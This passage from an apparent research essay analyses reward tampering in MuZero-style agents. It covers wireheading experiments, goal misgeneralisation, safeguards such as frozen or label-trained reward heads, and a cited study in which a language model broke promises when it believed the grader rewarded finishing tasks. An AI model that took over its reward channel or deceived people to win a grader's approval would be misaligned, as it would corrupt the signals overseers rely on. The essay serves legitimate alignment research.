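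Byrnes's argument is strongest for tampering that the agent can foresee but is unlikely to do by accident. An agent that ranks painting low doesn't collect the evidence that would raise the ranking. But MuZero's play is partly random, so it will probably try any tampering that takes only a step or two.

Some agents would also have a reason to test tampering deliberately. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. Either the reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard, or it is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the agent's experience until it takes over the keyboard. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that it is worth 5 in total. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 per step forever if the keyboard hypothesis is true, which is worth 10. If it is false, the agent gets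 nothing for one step and goes back to work, which is worth 4.5. If $q$ is the probability of the keyboard hypothesis, a test is worthwhile when

$$10q + 4.5(1-q) > 5, \qquad\text{that is, } q > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

A sufficiently pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the hypothesis that gives it the lower value, would refuse because 4.5 is less than 5. MuZero doesn't make either calculation, since its reward head outputs one prediction and keeps no record of rival explanations.

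More capable agents may be able to predict that tampering increases reward without first trying it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that people can see how such exploits lead to reward, and finds no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't. But a system that predicts the reward correctly will choose to tamper only if it uses that prediction to score its plans.

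### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it unless training also strengthened computations about reward. He adds that a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the robot to stop collecting rubbish.

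Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward, though he thinks its main lessons apply more widely. MuZero is a harder case for him because it has a component trained to predict reward, and it searches for plans that raise that component's output. But predicted reward can differ from actual reward. If the component scores pictures at 0, the agent maximises predicted reward by fetching diamonds and receives slightly less actual reward than it could.

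In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano objects that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world gets more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the first policy over time, unless reward and task completion coincide perfectly. Byrnes replies that an agent may come to favour the task while the two still coincide, and then avoid situations that would change this. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if the two differ only in rare, extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes control of its reward. He finds it less plausible if small differences are always present, as when people rate the agent's work and it can almost always score slightly better by predicting what they will like.

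Finnveden's distinction applies to the reward head. Frequent small differences keep producing prediction errors, which train the head to predict what people actually reward, but a single large opportunity to tamper produces no error until the agent takes it.

Turner described an agent that avoids a highly rewarding blueberry because it foresees how the reward would change its later behaviour. Jacob Cannell replied that any sensible model-based agent would go for the blueberry. He bet that EfficientZero, an agent close to MuZero, would do so, but he gave no experimental result.

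### What training leaves open

Training can leave an agent's goal undetermined even if the reward is exactly right. The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects a coin. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead. The two goals were strongly correlated in training but not afterwards. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

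In CoinRun, the agent learned to pursue neither the reward it was trained on nor the goal its designer intended. The result therefore counts against assuming that training on a reward produces an agent that pursues either one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* even treats reward tampering as one kind of goal misgeneralisation.

Later work examined which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal object and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to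 fit the scores.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the new goal had none of the old features. If the two goals shared a feature, the other feature of the second goal gained much less value than it otherwise would have. "Finders keepers" predicts this pattern. But the agents had no world model or reward head, so the result supports Byrnes's idea about learning in general and does not test it in MuZero.

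*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible if training approximately maximises expected reward, but not if it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for that environment. If the coin lies away from the end in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that always runs to the end still gets 99 per cent of the possible reward, but its regret is as large as possible in the other 1 per cent. In grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust than the standard method, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

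This remedy works only if the reward distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one somewhere in training. In the vault, painting is the best policy for the received reward, so it has zero regret.

### When tampering is available during training

The tampering premise seems obvious if a reward signal has no upper limit. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid world in which one tile lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about $10^{16}$, far more than it could earn without tampering. A bounded reward might seem safer because it limits what the agent can gain by tampering.

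In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with agents that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, that grew over time. Besides the task reward, the agent received a reward at each step equal to the drop in $D = \sum_k h_k^2$, where $h_k$ is the level of need $k$. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting value of $D$ minus its final value. All needs start at 0.5, so the total can't exceed $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Metoyer then added an action that set all needs to zero.

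The best policy uses the reset action once or twice and still solves the task. In 200 sampled layouts, such plans always earned at least 1.46, well above the most an agent could earn without solving the task. But only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task when the reset action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run solved it.

Metoyer calls this wireheading, but the agents' policies stayed close to uniform. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions presses the reset on one step in seven without preferring it. The result is therefore better evidence that an easy source of reward can prevent learning than that the agents pursued reward. It also shows that a designer can't predict behaviour just by working out which policy gets the most reward.

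Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, repeated the test with a reward chosen by an automated search for rewards that helped agents learn. The reset action was absent during this search. When Metoyer added it, average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with only the task reward. A reward that works well may therefore fail once agents have an opportunity to tamper.

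### Three changes to the agent

A designer could try to break the argument by freezing the reward head, by training it on labels of world states, or by training the encoder on observations as well. These changes affect different premises:

| Change | Premise removed | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward head | Learning, but only from rewards received after the freeze | The head already scores tampering low, and latent states keep their meaning |
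| Train the head on labels of world states | Fitting to received reward | The labels are correct, the agent can't influence them, and the latent state keeps T and P apart |
| Train the encoder on observations | None | Another target makes the head score T and P differently |

Freezing the reward head preserves whatever it has learned. If the designer freezes it after the agent has painted many pictures, the head will score T and P at 1 forever. If the designer freezes it earlier, the outcome depends on whether $x$ is below 0.979. The value head then has to learn from the frozen head's outputs, because learning from received rewards would bring tampering back into the search. The encoder and the dynamics network must not drift either, or the frozen head will receive latent states unlike those it was trained on.

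The agent must also be unable or unwilling to replace the head. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in a text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Hibbard answers that the agent judges such changes by its current utility function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests basing reward on the future states the agent's model anticipates. The designer can then penalise a plan to overwrite the reward function before the agent carries it out.

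Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a more flexible form of freezing. Their agents learn a reward model and a value function. When a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

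Let $J^*$ be the return under the intended reward and $\hat J$ the score, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If the method accepts an experience, the policy $\pi^+$ trained with it scores at least as high as the policy $\pi^0$ trained without it, so

$$J^*(\pi^+) \;\geq\; \hat J(\pi^+) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; \hat J(\pi^0) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; J^*(\pi^0) - 2\varepsilon$$

An accepted experience can therefore reduce the intended return by at most $2\varepsilon$. This guarantee depends on the assumption that the learned score is already close to the intended one.

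In four grid worlds and three tasks with simulated bodies, the method performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faulty reward. But Opryshko and colleagues needed initial data without tampering, which they collected for the grid worlds in versions where tampering was impossible. Most experiments also used the true dynamics to score the two copies. In one task, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, they supplied a transition model free of this delusion. An agent that had to learn its own transition model might not learn one that is free of it.

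In the vault, this method would reject painting if the head scored pictures at 0. If the head already scored them at 1, the reward would match the prediction, and the agent would learn from the picture unchecked.

Training the head on labels changes its target. If the labeller opens the vault, T is labelled 1 and both P and E are labelled 0. Fetching then beats painting, as it did when the utility "diamond present" replaced the screen's reward. The agent now treats T and P differently because of the diamond, which most of the theories of content discussed earlier require before the latent state for T can stand for a diamond. But if the labeller looks only at the screen, P is also labelled 1, and the original argument applies to labels instead of rewards. The same happens if labelling continues while the agent runs and the agent can deceive the labeller.

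Everitt and Hutter propose a related change for agents that have only a reward signal. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and maximises that utility. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined by its own beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead. The designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering, but the agent must have suitable beliefs about how reward relates to utility.

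Even without tampering, a learned head may score the wrong states highly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents trained on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function also rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a mistaken reward of just over 0.01 at every step forever is worth more than a single real reward of 1. Labels must therefore distinguish reaching the goal from being about to reach it, and small errors matter most in states where the agent can remain.

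All four premises still hold when the encoder is trained on observations. Reconstructing the second camera's image can make the latent state distinguish T from P, but the head still receives a target of 1 for both. The change is useful because a head trained on labels can use that distinction. It might also help the agent work out how to tamper, since a model that represents the camera and the screen can predict the effect of putting a picture between them.

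### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

In the original vault, diamonds, a filled screen and reward always occur together when the agent fetches. An experiment has to separate them after training, without first rewarding the agent for the new options. Suppose the second camera also sees a lamp that lights whenever the reward device fires. Three options with equal costs would then distinguish the possible goals:

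| Option | Diamond in vault | Screen shows a diamond | Reward device fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch with the first camera unplugged | Yes | No | No |
| Paint with the reward device disconnected from the screen | No | Yes | No |
| Press a switch wired to the reward device | No | No | Yes |

The experiment could run in four stages:

1. Train an encoder to reconstruct images of all the devices, then freeze it.
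2. Train the rest of a MuZero-style agent with only fetching available.
3. Freeze the reward head, value head and policy network, and let the dynamics network learn from recordings what the other options do, with no reward targets.
4. Let the agent choose among the three options.

If the agent presses the switch, its learned goal includes reward from a source it has not tried. If it fetches, its goal is diamonds, at least for now. Researchers could read the heads' outputs and repeat the test without the policy network or value head to see which part determines the choice. They could then resume normal training and count how many rewarded presses it takes to change a preference for fetching. If freezing the heads or training them on labels works, agents with those heads should keep the preference. The experiment would need many runs with different objects, because agents learn to value some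 features more easily than others.

This test doesn't work on plain MuZero because, without reward targets, it has no training signal in the third stage and can't learn what the new options do. Rewarding it for trying them would change the preference that the experiment is meant to measure.

Opryshko and colleagues' experiments share some of this design, since their agents plan their learning around a learned reward model. But the experiments tested whether a safeguard preserves the intended behaviour, not which feature the reward model was tracking before tampering became possible.

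A study of language models comes closer to the key step of changing what the agent believes about reward without rewarding it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

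The experiment used two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The later checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they implied that it rewards honesty. The earlier checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Further reinforcement learning had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader rewards.

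This counts against the general claim that reward training leaves agents indifferent to reward, at least for models with extensive knowledge of how training works. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval for some further purpose. These models also don't search over latent states scored by a reward head, so the result doesn't establish how MuZero's reward head would score an untried switch.
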